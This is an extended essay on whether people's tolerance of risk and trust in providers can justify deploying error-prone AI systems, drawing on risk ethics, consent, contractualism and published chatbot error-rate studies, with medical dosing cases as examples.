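# Can public tolerance of risk and trust in providers justify deploying unreliable AI systems?

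## The argument and what it has to show

Chatbots, driverless cars and programs that read medical scans are artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which learn their behaviour from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a programmer. They are useful, but they make mistakes, often with no sign to the user that an answer is wrong. One defence of offering them for serious work anyway is that the risk is the public's to take, because people know about the mistakes and still use the systems, and trust the company behind a system when they cannot judge it themselves. Whether this defence succeeds depends partly on ethics and partly on facts about what people know, what they do and whether the companies deserve their trust.

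A parent whose two-year-old has a fever at two in the morning might ask ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, how much paracetamol syrup (acetaminophen in the US) to give. A correct dose is 10 to 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so a child of 12 kilograms needs 120 to 180 milligrams. If the syrup contains 120 milligrams in every 5 millilitres, the child needs 5 to 7.5 millilitres. But if the chatbot's answer is based on that strength and the syrup is actually twice as strong, the child gets double the intended dose.

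Health questions of this general kind are very common. In OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), the company put the number of people who bring one to ChatGPT at more than 40 million a day. It added that seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside clinic hours, meaning 8am to 5pm. (Those hours fill only 45 of the 168 in a week if weekends do not count, so the share is about what an even spread round the clock would give. It still means that most people who ask have no clinic open to ask instead.)

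Relying on the parent's own guess is not safe. *Accuracy of Caregiver Dosing of Acetaminophen and Ibuprofen for Febrile Children* (Alqahtani, Shati and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 330 caregivers at a Saudi emergency department in 2022 and found that 24.5% had given the right dose, 35.8% too little and 12.1% too much, while the rest did not know. The sample probably understates how often caregivers in general get the dose right, since children whose fever came down at home had less reason to be there, but the shortfall is large. Chatbots also have weaknesses with doses. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche, 2026) tested four chatbots on the prescriptions of 100 elderly patients and found, with some variation between chatbots, that the answers got worse as kidney function fell and the number of drugs grew. Those were 2024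 versions, so the scores are out of date, but the newer *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) also reported inaccurate and inconsistent dosing advice for patients with kidney impairment.

### The terms

In this case, OpenAI is the *provider*, the company that makes an AI system and offers it to others. The parent is the *deployer*, who uses the system for a task. In other cases, the deployer might be a hospital or a court. The child is a *third party*, who is exposed to the system's errors without having chosen to use it.

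*Reliability* is how regularly a system gives correct output across the range of cases it is used for. An *unreliable system* fails so often, or so unpredictably, that nobody can safely act on its output without checking it when errors would have serious consequences. Reliability therefore depends on the task as well as the system, and a chatbot may be reliable for spelling but not for drug doses. Reliability also differs from repeatability. When Barbonus and colleagues asked their questions again eight days later, the overall scores barely changed, but that consistency is little reassurance where the first answer was poor.

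*Reliance* is acting on a system's output, regardless of one's opinion of it. The parent who measures out the 6 millilitres that the chatbot named is relying on it. A parent who has misgivings but goes ahead because the pharmacy is shut relies on the chatbot as much as one who never thinks about it. *Trust* is the willingness to depend on a system or a provider without checking. It is well placed only when there is *trustworthiness*, the competence and commitment that would justify it. *Overtrust* is trust greater than the record warrants. *Automation bias* is the tendency, closer to a habit than an opinion, to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, as when the parent doesn't look at the dosing table on the leaflet in the box.

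The moral question depends mostly on the difference between an *accepted risk*, which people in fact put up with, and an *acceptable risk*, which it is right to let people bear. Many people accept the risk of smoking cigarettes, for example, though it is far from acceptable.

### The four premises

Set out in full, the defence runs as follows.

1. People know that AI systems err, and they use them anyway.
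2. This shows that they judge the benefits worth the risks.
3. Where they cannot judge for themselves, they trust providers, who have reputations and liabilities at stake.
4. It is right to impose a risk that people have accepted in this way.

If all four hold, a provider may offer an unreliable system, and a deployer may use it, before anyone has shown that it is safe. The list is a reconstruction, because companies and officials have stated parts of it but none of those quoted below has stated all of it.

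The move from use to judgement relies on *revealed preference*, which an observer infers from what people do, as opposed to *expressed preference*, which people state when asked. Economists often make such inferences, and they work best where buyers can see what they are getting. The parent cannot see this, because nothing in a chatbot's answer shows how often such answers are wrong, and one child's recovery is weak evidence either way. The argument therefore needs its premise about trust. A company with a reputation to lose and lawsuits to fear has a motive to keep errors down, and the user can rely on that motive without inspecting the system.

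So the premises depend on one another. Users who do not know that the chatbot errs have not weighed its errors by choosing to use it, and their trust in the provider cannot replace the judgement they could not form if that trust is overtrust. Even if all the facts are as the argument requires, they establish only that people accept the risk. To conclude that the risk is acceptable, the argument also needs a claim about the ethics of consent. That claim is harder to defend than it looks, because the child who swallows the syrup is not the person who accepted the risk.

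### Boiten's objection

The defence is a reply to people who think engineers should not release such systems for serious work, whatever the public thinks of them. Eerke Boiten, Professor of Cyber Security at De Montfort University, made that case in an article for BCS, the British chartered institute for IT. He argues that current AI, by which he means systems built on large neural networks, is unmanageable as engineering, and that using it in serious contexts is therefore irresponsible.

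Boiten starts from compositionality, the property that lets engineers understand a program from the meanings of its parts and the way they fit together. Suppose a hospital writes a dose calculator. Programmers can separately test the parts that look up each drug's permitted range, multiply by body weight and convert to millilitres. If each part is correct and the parts are combined correctly, the calculator is correct. A neural network can't be understood part by part in this way. It consists of millions of simple units, each following an exact formula with numerical weights set by training. Engineers can predict little about what the whole network will do from the formulas and the connections between units. Boiten calls such behaviour "emergent", and notes that his informal definitions of emergence and compositionality are almost exact opposites.

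He argues that engineers can therefore only test the finished system from the outside, and that such testing never reveals much. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all. Many of the systems are also stochastic, meaning that the same question can get different answers, so a correct answer in a test shows that the system can get the question right, but not how often it will. Testers of ordinary software can at least measure how much of the program their tests have exercised, but this measure is meaningless for a neural network because the entire system takes part in every computation.

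The same problem affects repairs. If testers find that a chatbot gives wrong ibuprofen doses for infants, the provider has to retrain the network, because no separate module handles ibuprofen. Retraining may cause errors in answers to unrelated questions, and those errors are hard to find. Boiten does not expect a human supervisor to explain much either, since a person "in the loop" can explain an output only by reasoning from the input data again.

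He does allow current AI in a limited role within a larger system, where something else reliably detects and manages its errors, and in fields such as weather prediction, where everyone already expects probabilities. He also has hopes for hybrids that join neural networks to explicit knowledge, conventional data retrieval or theorem proving. A chatbot might well meet his conditions if an ordinary program rejected any suggested dose above 15 milligrams per kilogram, but not if the parent giving the syrup relies on the chatbot alone.

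Boiten also believed that the generative systems of the time were a dead end. He predicted that exponential increases in data and effort would bring modest gains in plausibility and no fundamental gain in reliability, though he said he would be happy to be wrong. Models have since improved far more than he expected, and they now correctly do a lot of difficult work that earlier models could not do at all.

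Such progress does not settle Boiten's separate claim about verification. A system can err less every year even if nobody can show, before its release, which cases it will get wrong. People can reasonably disagree about how worrying that is. Nobody verifies a doctor part by part either; hospitals rely on training, supervision and past record. A long record of use could serve the same purpose for a chatbot, if somebody counts the errors and the system does not change. Boiten's complaint about repairs still has force on the second condition, because every retraining makes the old record a somewhat worse guide to the new system.

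A defender of the four premises can accept all of Boiten's engineering claims and still disagree about who should decide whether to deploy a system. Boiten treats that decision as a matter of professional responsibility. The defender can object that a professional who withholds a useful system from people who know its faults and still want it substitutes his own judgement for theirs.

### Who has said what

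The closest official parallel to the whole argument concerns nuclear power. After a public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor, Britain's regulator of industrial risk, the Health and Safety Executive, explained its thinking to the general public in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). The report defined tolerability as "a willingness to live with a risk so as to secure certain benefits", in the confidence that someone is controlling the risk properly. This definition includes both the argument's weighing of benefits and its appeal to trust.

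The Health and Safety Executive's conditions are stricter, though. On its account, tolerating a risk means keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible. (It reserved "acceptable" for risks that people will take more or less as they are. That is still a fact about attitudes, so this report would call such a risk accepted.) The confidence was to rest on an inspectorate with the power to refuse a licence, whereas the AI argument relies on the company's stake in its reputation. Because people do not bear industrial risks of their own free will, the Executive held that only public discussion, representative institutions and legal processes could decide whether to run them. It also observed that people want the risks others impose on them to be very low compared with those they choose for themselves.

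Among AI companies, OpenAI comes closest to this argument with its case for *iterative deployment*, the policy of releasing a series of steadily more capable systems and learning from each. After it opened its models to outside developers in June 2020, OpenAI reasoned that the risks were poorly understood, so it would proceed by continuous iteration. Its 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* added a role for the public, arguing that gradual release lets people "personally experience the benefits and downsides" and work out together what they want while the stakes are fairly low. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told TIME that year that society could adapt because the public was "much smarter and savvier" than many supposed experts believed. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later stated the position more firmly, as a general principle that "deployment aids rather than opposes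 safety".

OpenAI's argument overlaps with the four premises less than it first appears to. Its main justification is that the company and society learn things from release that make later systems safer, which could be true even if today's users had no idea what they were accepting. In the four-premise argument, people already know the risks and their knowledge helps to justify the release, whereas in OpenAI's version they find out by using the product. That may be the only way to find out some things, but then the earliest users' choices cannot count as informed. OpenAI has also said more than once that the downsides of deployment could come to outweigh the upsides. In 2023 it wrote that it would change its plans if that happened, and it later described limiting a risky model to trusted users or controlled settings. It did not claim that users' acceptance makes it right to expose other people.

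Altman (2026) restated the policy that April in *Our principles* and conceded that AI's emergent behaviours "will become increasingly difficult to predict". This is nearly Boiten's premise. Boiten concludes from it that responsible people should keep such systems out of serious work, while Altman concludes that they should release them carefully, in steps, and watch what happens. Much therefore depends on whether the errors that appear in use are small and reversible, and whether anyone notices them.

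The most direct statement about public tolerance comes from Tekedra Mawakana, co-chief executive of the driverless taxi company Waymo. In October 2025 an interviewer asked her whether society would accept a death potentially caused by a robotaxi if robotaxis had reduced road deaths overall. "I think that society will," she replied, according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*. Her answer is a prediction about what risk society will accept. She gave different conditions for what would make deployment right. She said that society should hold companies to a high safety standard, and that a company that hides its record has not done what it must to "earn the right to make the roads safer".

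Altman also said on OpenAI's own podcast in June 2025 that people have "a very high degree of trust in ChatGPT", which he found interesting because AI hallucinates, meaning that it confidently invents things. "It should be the tech that you don't trust that much," he added, according to NDTV's *Don't Trust That Much*. Taken at face value, the head of the leading provider was describing overtrust in his own product. That fits poorly with the claim that people use these systems knowing the risks. It fits better with the claim about providers, since a company whose chief warns customers against excessive trust is showing some of the candour that would make it trustworthy. In the same conversation he said that altering answers for whoever paid most would be a "trust destroying moment", so he plainly cares about reputation. But his example was corrupted answers, which would cause a scandal. Concern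 for reputation may do less to prevent ordinary wrong answers, because most users never find out about them.

### What kind of evidence bears on each premise

Usage figures help show whether people use systems that make mistakes, but they cannot show what those people know about the systems. That requires surveys and tests of belief with fairly specific questions, because nearly anyone will agree that a chatbot can be wrong. To make the decision, the parent needs some idea of how often the chatbot is wrong about a syrup dose and which details it must be given to get the dose right.

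We need evidence of how people behave when faced with errors before we can infer from their use of a system that they have weighed its risks. Experimenters can plant mistakes in a system's output and count how many the users catch. Outside the laboratory, records of accidents and usage may show whether people cut back after bad news, as they presumably would if they were weighing the risks. It also matters whether people chose to use the system, because an employee's use of software that a manager requires is very weak evidence of what the employee thinks of the risks.

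The argument has to establish both that people trust AI providers and that they are right to. Surveys can show whether people trust the companies, and which ones. Evidence that the trust is justified has to come from what the companies disclose about failures, what liability they accept in their terms of service, and what courts and regulators have found.

Whether acceptance makes it right to impose a risk is a moral question that measurement can't settle. But which cases the moral argument can cover depends on facts, especially who bears the consequences of the errors and whether that person agreed to anything. It also depends on what would have happened without the system. For the child with the fever, a parent would have had to guess.

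## Whether accepting a risk makes it right to impose it

The fourth premise is that it is right to impose a risk that people have accepted. Even if the other three are true, the defence needs this moral premise to conclude that an accepted risk is acceptable.

People accept such different levels of risk that their behaviour alone cannot set a standard. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) cites evidence that smoking shortens the lives of up to half of smokers, who smoke anyway. The most common proposals for a risk of death small enough to disregard are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Hansson adds that these figures only describe what people accept. A company that inferred the right level of risk from people's behaviour could find support for almost any level between 1 in 2 and 1 in a million.

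### The comparison with medicine and transport

Accepting one risk does not in itself give people a reason to accept a smaller one. A defender of AI can argue that medicine and transport are imperfect too, and that nobody proposes to ban them. *Fallacies of risk* (Hansson, 2004) calls one form of this argument the sheer size fallacy. *Fallacies of Risk* (Judith Curry, 2013) reproduces it as follows: people accept X, Y is a smaller risk than X, and they should therefore accept Y. But a mother who drives her feverish child to hospital accepts the danger of the road to get the child treated. This gives her no reason to accept a smaller danger from a chatbot's dosing advice, and if she uses the chatbot as well, the child faces both dangers.

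The reply is much stronger when the new risk replaces an old one. If driverless cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, whoever keeps them off the road leaves people exposed to the greater risk and is responsible for the resulting injuries. That argument is valid, but it depends on evidence that the system does better than whatever people would otherwise use, whereas the four premises were meant to justify deployment before anyone had shown that the system was safe.

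### What makes consent count

Consent is the most likely candidate for the missing moral premise. Except in emergencies, a patient's consent makes surgery permissible when it would otherwise be assault. But medical ethics requires that consent be informed and voluntary, that it come from the person exposed to the risk or someone entitled to decide for them, and that the person exposed be free to withdraw it.

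Ruth and Omar are hypothetical patients in their seventies with weak kidneys. Both take gabapentin, a nerve pain drug that the kidneys clear from the body. As kidney function falls, the dose has to come down, or the drug builds up and makes the patient drowsy and unsteady. Ruth asks a chatbot whether her dose is still right. Omar asks his doctor, who types the question into the same chatbot and passes on the answer without saying where it came from. The chatbot gives a dose that is too high, and both patients fall and break a hip.

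Ruth knows that chatbots make mistakes, but to give informed consent she also needs a rough idea of how often they get doses wrong for people with weak kidneys, how much harm an overdose can do and what a pharmacist could offer instead. A line under the chat box telling her to check important information gives her none of this. She does not need exact figures, since patients can validly agree to a new operation whose risks surgeons know only roughly. But the surgeon has to admit that the risks are uncertain, and a provider that does not know its error rate for kidney patients could admit that too.

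Her choice is voluntary if she could have rung the pharmacy and preferred not to. It is less clear whether she chose freely if the pharmacy is shut or she cannot afford a doctor. Having only bad options does not by itself cancel consent, because a patient who agrees to an amputation to save her life has still consented. The provider also did not close the pharmacy. Still, her use of the chatbot in those circumstances is weak evidence that she thinks well of it. If a health service closed the pharmacy because chatbots were available, it could hardly cite her use of one as a free choice.

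Ruth also decides for herself. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) proposes sorting people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or make the decision about it, then looking for ethically problematic combinations of these roles. Ruth has all three roles. Omar bears the risk and may benefit, but the doctor makes the decision and saves ten minutes. The parent who gives a child medicine on a chatbot's advice falls between these cases, because parents may consent for their children, but only in the child's interest.

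Ruth can stop using the chatbot whenever she likes, but this won't undo a dose she has already taken. Omar cannot withdraw from something he has never heard of, nor can he have given informed or voluntary consent to it.

The doctor could reasonably argue that patients do not consent to the textbooks on a doctor's shelf, and Omar would probably find it tedious to approve each one. He agreed to the doctor's judgement, which includes the choice of tools. If the doctor checked the chatbot's dose against a drug reference and Omar's latest blood test, Omar got what he agreed to, and the chatbot was a kind of textbook. If the doctor passed the answer on unchecked, Omar got the chatbot's output presented as the doctor's judgement, which he did not consent to. The doctor's silence also puts Omar at a disadvantage after the fall. Communications of the ACM's *Trust Is Not Enough* points out that people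 harmed by a system cannot challenge the result unless they know that someone used one.

### The charge of paternalism

The defence is strongest in Ruth's case. If she understands the risk and only her own body is at stake, anyone who stops her treats her like a child. John Stuart Mill gave the classic version of this objection in *On Liberty* (1859), using the example of a man about to step on to an unsafe bridge. Mill thought a passer-by may grab the man if there is no time to warn him, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge might hold, and the man is an adult in his right mind, others should warn him and then let him choose.

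Mill's view does not excuse a provider that fails to warn. If the provider publishes how often its chatbot gets doses wrong, or makes it ask about kidney function before it answers, Ruth keeps every option she had. The charge of paternalism applies only to rules that take an option away for her own good, such as a ban on dosing answers. Such a ban would also do harm, because many people who ask at night would guess instead, and in the Saudi survey of caregivers only about a quarter had given a feverish child the right dose.

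Some restrictions may still be justified. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that users who choose how much risk an AI agent takes on their behalf accept part of the responsibility. It adds, while calling the point controversial, that developers may have paternalistic reasons to rule out unreasonable choices, and compares this with deciding whether to limit the speed of a driverless car. The comparison is imperfect, because a speed limit protects pedestrians as well as the passenger. Similarly, a rule that doctors must check a chatbot's doses is not paternalistic towards Omar, because it protects him from somebody else's decision.

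### When nobody can ask everyone

Many risks are like Omar's in this respect. In *Risk*, the American philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1998) distinguishes individual risks such as eating saturated fat, which people more or less choose, from societal risks such as a liquefied gas plant, which others tend to impose on them. If societal risks required everyone's actual consent, ordinary life would stop. Hansson observes that anyone could then forbid a stranger to drive through town, and the stranger could forbid them to heat their house with coal.

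The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that the traditional view of rights has no principled way to set a probability, say one in a million, below which people may impose a risk without consent. That view sets no minimum for the size of a harm either, since on it stealing a penny violates the owner's rights as surely as stealing a fortune.

A critic of AI therefore can't win the argument just by saying that Omar never agreed to the risk, since he never agreed to the risk from ambulances speeding past his house either. Both sides need to explain when it is right to impose a risk on someone who has not consented.

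### Adding up risks and benefits

Economists usually answer by adding up an action's risks, costs and benefits. Shrader-Frechette (2005), in *A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis*, describes three steps: list them all, convert them into money, and see whether the total is positive. Each person's share of the total is their *compensating variation*, the sum that would leave them as well off as before the change. In her example, a university considers doubling its parking fee from $200 to $400 to build a garage. Susan, who needs to look neat for her job, would be $100 better off even after paying. Sally, who is living on her savings and doesn't mind the mud, would be $200 worse off. With only these two students, the total is minus $100 and the university should not build, but with three students like Susan for every one like Sally, the total is positive and it should.

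If it does build, nobody has to give Sally her $200. According to *The Social Mismanagement of Risk* (Linnerooth-Buyer, 1993), the method's main ethical premise is that the gainers must gain enough to be able to compensate the losers, even if they never do. Analysts using the method also assume that each person is the best judge of her own welfare, and they infer her preferences from her choices in the market. The four premises rely on the same inference from use to judgement, and the engineer Chauncey Starr applied it to technological risks.

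Where there is no market, an analyst can ask what people would pay to avoid a risk or what they would want in return for bearing it. These sums can differ enormously. As Linnerooth-Buyer notes, someone facing certain death can pay no more than her total wealth to escape it, but most people would not agree to die for any amount. In choosing which question to ask, the analyst makes an assumption about rights. If she asks what Omar would pay to keep chatbots out of his prescriptions, she assumes that the doctor is entitled to use them, whereas if she asks what he would want in return for accepting them, she assumes that he is entitled to refuse.

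Critics say the method trades away things that nobody should trade, such as a person's right not to get cancer from someone else's activities. Shrader-Frechette replies that the arithmetic is neutral and people can put whatever values they like into it. Analysts can count unfairly distributed risks more heavily, or even give a violation of rights a value of minus infinity. Before adding anything up, they can also rule out a food preservative that would kill people with diabetes. She blames the method's bad name on users who favoured one political outlook and then presented their results as objective. She also argues that no society can reduce risk to zero or afford to save every life, a practical point that critics often avoid. Somebody therefore has to choose, she says, and appealing to wisdom doesn't settle whose wisdom should count.

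The practical point seems right to most people who have had to set a budget, but the claim of neutrality helps the defence of AI less than it might appear to. If the weights can express any moral view, the moral premise comes from whoever sets them. A weight of minus infinity is also a problem when a violation is only possible, because any probability above zero multiplied by minus infinity is still minus infinity. Every option with some risk of violating a right would then be equally forbidden, which brings back the standstill that made adding up attractive. Shrader-Frechette concedes that people have interpreted the method in ways that serve the majority but not always the minority.

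### Hansson's right not to be exposed

In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) objects that the usual method of adding up risks and benefits ignores who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. Mainstream economists, by comparison, do not approve of moving goods from one person to another without consent. Rich people can refuse to give a poor woman money, but under standard risk analysis they can expose her to danger against her will if they gain enough from it.

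Hansson starts from the premise that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by other people's actions, though other considerations can override it. He tries out rules for when they do. Requiring only that benefits exceed risks would let one person suffer for another's gain. Requiring that the exposed person herself benefit would be too strict, because it would forbid other people's driving, which is of no use to her. Hansson therefore allows exchanges in which she bears the risk of their driving and they bear the risk of hers. He then extends this to exchanges between different risks. For example, one family may live near a factory whose product they never buy, while the people near another factory put up with the fumes from making something the family does buy.

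An exchange of this kind could benefit everyone and still be unjust, for example if one class of workers does all the dangerous jobs and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson's final rule therefore lets others put a person at risk only within a wider arrangement of shared risks that leaves her better off and gives her a fair share of the benefits. He calls this a preliminary proposal that needs more detail.

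Hansson also describes a case in which minimizing expected deaths seems to be the wrong choice. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only competent repairman, who can stop the leak but has a 90% chance of dying, or they can vent the gas over 10,000 neighbours, each of whom would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 if the repairman goes and 10 if the gas is vented, so minimizing expected deaths means sending him. Hansson claims only that a rational person may refuse to send him, and even this is debatable with ten lives at stake. But much of the difficulty disappears if the repairman volunteers.

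Hansson's rule permits more uses of AI than its starting point suggests. A pedestrian who never takes a driverless taxi still benefits if such taxis hit fewer people. Omar benefits if chatbots help his doctor avoid more errors than they cause. But neither of them benefits merely because other people are willing to use the system, so the rule requires a provider to show how the exposed person benefits.

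### What each person could accept in advance

Contractualists judge a rule by whether anyone could reasonably reject it. In T. M. Scanlon's version, objections must come from individuals, and the objection of the person with the heaviest burden prevails. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) gives the example of Bob, whose death would spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob's objection prevails because the discomforts are not added together, and no other person's complaint comes close to his.

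This gives defenders of AI their best argument about people like Omar, who have not consented but perhaps would have, since a sensible patient would want doctors to use whatever tools work best. But it is hard to decide what people would have agreed to. Hansson notes that philosophers have never found a single rule for dealing with uncertainty that everyone in such an imaginary agreement would adopt. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, objects that people differ in how much risk they like, so some could reasonably reject a threshold that suits others. A sensible patient's answer would also depend on how well the tool works, so hypothetical consent cannot justify using the tool without evidence about its errors.

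Contractualists also disagree about whether to judge a risk before or after it has done its harm. Endörfer discusses air travel, with people who live under the flight paths and never fly. Debris from planes will injure each of them with a chance of one in a million over a lifetime. On the *ex ante* view, which judges each person's prospects in advance, this is a tiny burden, and it would be worse to deprive travellers of flying. On the *ex post* view, what counts is the full injury to whoever the debris will hit. With ten million people under the flight paths the expected number of injuries is ten, so it is practically certain that somebody will have that complaint, and it outweighs any traveller's loss. (Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable when each of *n* people has about a 1 in *n* chance of it. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one injury is then only about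 63%, so his description of it as near certainty needs a somewhat higher risk.)

The ex post view seems to forbid far too much, but Endörfer argues that compensation solves this problem. Suppose $500,000 fully makes up for the injury. An airline could promise that sum to anyone the debris hits, or it could give everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance, which is $500,000 multiplied by the one-in-a-million chance of injury. A risk-neutral person who judges only by prospects has no reason to prefer the promise, and if the airline offers a dollar in advance, she should prefer the dollar. Yet it would be callous to tell Jeb, an Amish farmer who has lost his arm, that he has already had his dollar. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) also rejects the ex ante view, because it has implications contractualists would find very hard to accept.

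Defenders of the ex ante view can answer that everyone has a duty to help Jeb anyway. Endörfer replies that if this duty is generous enough to compensate Jeb for his arm, it also removes the ex post objection to flying, and with it the main reason for preferring the ex ante view. If the duty covers only the trip to hospital, he argues, the callousness remains. His argument is persuasive for harms that money can repair, but less so for deaths. A free chatbot is like the dollar in some ways, because it gives every user a small benefit in advance but does nothing for the few people its errors injure.

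### A third party who gains nothing

An invented example shows how much these theories differ. A health service lets a chatbot set doses, which frees enough of its doctors' time for them to see a million patients a week sooner. Each of those patients values the earlier appointment at £20. Another 20,000 patients have kidney disease and already see specialists without delay, so they gain nothing. The chatbot's errors give each of them a 1 in 2,000 chance of a serious fall, or ten expected falls in total. Suppose £500,000 would make up for each fall.

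Adding up the benefits and harms favours the scheme, by £20 million to £5 million. An ex ante contractualist would reject it, because each kidney patient bears an expected loss of £250 (£500,000 divided by 2,000) and nobody else stands to lose more than £20 without the scheme. If the same ten falls were spread over a million people who gain nothing, each would bear an expected loss of only £5, and the ex ante objection would no longer apply, although just as many people would be hurt. An ex post contractualist would object in both cases, because somebody will suffer a £500,000 injury so that others can be seen a week earlier.

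Most of the disagreement ends if the health service pays the injured full compensation. This costs £5 for each of the million people who gain, which leaves each of them £15 better off. Hansson might still object, because the kidney patients, though no worse off, would have no share of the gain unless they benefit from other parts of the same health service. He would presumably want some of the remaining £15 million to go to them.

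The harm done by withholding the scheme matters under all these theories. If a week's delay means that one patient's cancer spreads, her complaint is as serious as that of any patient who falls, and a contractualist has to count it. A regulator who looks only at the people the chatbot harms will overlook her. The benefit to patients like her is a good reason to deploy some imperfect systems, and the public's tolerance of the errors adds little to that reason.

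### Trusting and relying

The defence appeals to trust where users cannot judge a system for themselves. Annette Baier's essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which greatly influenced the modern philosophical discussion of trust, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trusting someone means making oneself vulnerable to them in the expectation of their good will, so their failure can be a betrayal and not only a disappointment. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, by contrast, merely relied on his regular walks to tell the time. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never undertaken to keep time for them.

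If Baier is right, it's doubtful whether anyone can trust a chatbot. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, report wide agreement that people rely on artefacts, but no such agreement that people can trust them. Some philosophers regard trusting an artefact as a category mistake. It makes little sense, for example, to feel betrayed by a car. Conversational AI makes the distinction between reliance and trust less clear because it uses human language, which is perhaps a reason to use the word "trust" more carefully.

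Not every account of trust requires good will. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, discuss the philosopher Thi Nguyen's view that trust is an unquestioning attitude. A climber trusts a rope in this sense when she stops thinking about it and concentrates on where to put her feet. Rathkopf and Heinrichs accept that people can have this attitude to AI, but deny that anyone should aim for it, at least among those who decide where to deploy such systems. They would rather cultivate trust in the institutions that manage the technology. (The two are easy to confuse, but trusting a prison system, as they say, is different from trusting a prisoner.)

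Rathkopf and Heinrichs also doubt that a good record justifies believing an AI's answer as much as a person's. Suppose an oncologist makes the right decision 950 times in 1,000 and a medical AI 990 times. The AI is more reliable, but some AI mistakes are what they call strange errors. In a well-known example, researchers made tiny changes to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. People know how doctors go wrong but have no comparable sense of when an AI will. Even so, a patient should probably choose the AI, which makes 10 mistakes to the oncologist's 50, unless its mistakes are much more harmful.

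People can still trust a provider, because a company consists of people who can make and break promises, so the defence's third premise at least makes sense. In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people should aim to place trust well rather than to increase it, because trusting the untrustworthy is a mistake. Placing trust well means looking for evidence that someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Omar can't check a gabapentin dose, but he can ask his doctor how she arrived at it and notice whether she answers directly. Ruth has no such relationship with a provider, and she can learn little from its reputation if its errors never become public.

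A provider's interests matter as well as its competence. Paaßen and colleagues imagine a health insurer that uses an AI to predict illness and sets premiums accordingly. Even if independent bodies certify the system, customers have reason to distrust it because the insurer profits from overestimating their risk. This distrust doesn't come from misunderstanding the technology. They argue that it is healthy, and that people can without contradiction trust a system for the task it was trained on and distrust it beyond that task.

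### Who is responsible when trust fails

Paaßen and colleagues borrow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger, which separates Ruth from Omar more sharply than the idea of consent does. People take a *risk* when harm may result from their own decision, and face a *danger* when it may come from outside. A sixteenth-century sailor who knows about pirates and chooses to cross the Atlantic risks capture. For an enslaved man forced aboard the same ship, capture is a danger. It is also a danger for a sailor who has never heard of pirates, because a person must know of a possible harm to risk it.

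For AI, this means that people who decide to use a system take a risk, while those affected by their decisions face a danger. Luhmann connected trust only with risk. Paaßen and colleagues conclude that it is meaningless to expect people to trust an AI system that is used on them, although as citizens they can question the institutions that use it. Omar can trust his doctor, but he has no trust in the chatbot, so no one can cite such trust as his acceptance of the danger. Ruth is taking a risk only if she knows that the chatbot might be wrong about her dose. If she doesn't know, she is like the sailor who has never heard of pirates, and typing the question herself changes little.

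The same distinction helps settle who is responsible. Trust transfers responsibility to a provider when the provider has invited people to rely on its system for a certain purpose and they have no practical way to check it. A company that advertises a chatbot for health questions has invited Ruth's trust in a way that Kant never invited his neighbours'. If she can't verify the chatbot's answer, the company can't hand the whole responsibility back by telling her to do so. She keeps some responsibility for her fall if she could easily have rung a pharmacist, and more if the provider told her plainly not to use the chatbot for doses.

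Omar's doctor is in a different position, because her trust in the provider may give her a claim against it but doesn't end her duty to Omar, who trusted her to check. She could be excused if the chatbot's answer had passed every check a careful doctor would make. Her trust in it doesn't excuse her, because she chose not to check and the danger fell on him.

Sometimes everyone involved will have an excuse. Communications of the ACM warns that developers tend to blame harmful errors on the unavoidable statistics of their systems, as though no one had decided to deploy those systems. It argues that people who are harmed should have a right to sue, whether or not the developer accepts blame. Rathkopf and Heinrichs think that some strange errors are nobody's fault because nobody could have foreseen them, and argue that victims should receive restitution even then. Under such a scheme, Omar could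 claim for his broken hip without proving that his doctor or the provider had done anything wrong.

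## How error rates, checking and trust combine

The chatbot's advice hurt Ruth and Omar only because nobody caught the mistake. If a pharmacist had checked either dose against the patient's latest kidney test, the patient would probably have got a smaller dose and not fallen. So the harm a system does depends on how often it is wrong and how often somebody notices in time.

### How often assistants are wrong

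Published error rates for AI assistants run from about 5% to more than 40%, partly because the assistants differ and partly because researchers count different things as errors.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They graded 2,709 answers from May and June 2025 and found a significant issue in 45% of them. The accompanying BBC/EBU toolkit defines a significant issue as one that "could materially mislead the user". The most common fault, in 31% of answers, was sourcing, such as a link to a page that did not support the claim. The journalists asked each assistant to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, which probably made sourcing harder than it is in ordinary use. Significant accuracy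 problems were less common, at 20% of answers, but some were glaring. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope more than a month after he died.

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* (2026) used a stricter count, which included any verifiable factual error, even a stock price off by a few dollars. About 30% of 12,542 answers had at least one error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. AI judges graded the answers and agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time, so the large gaps between chatbots are more reliable than the exact figures.

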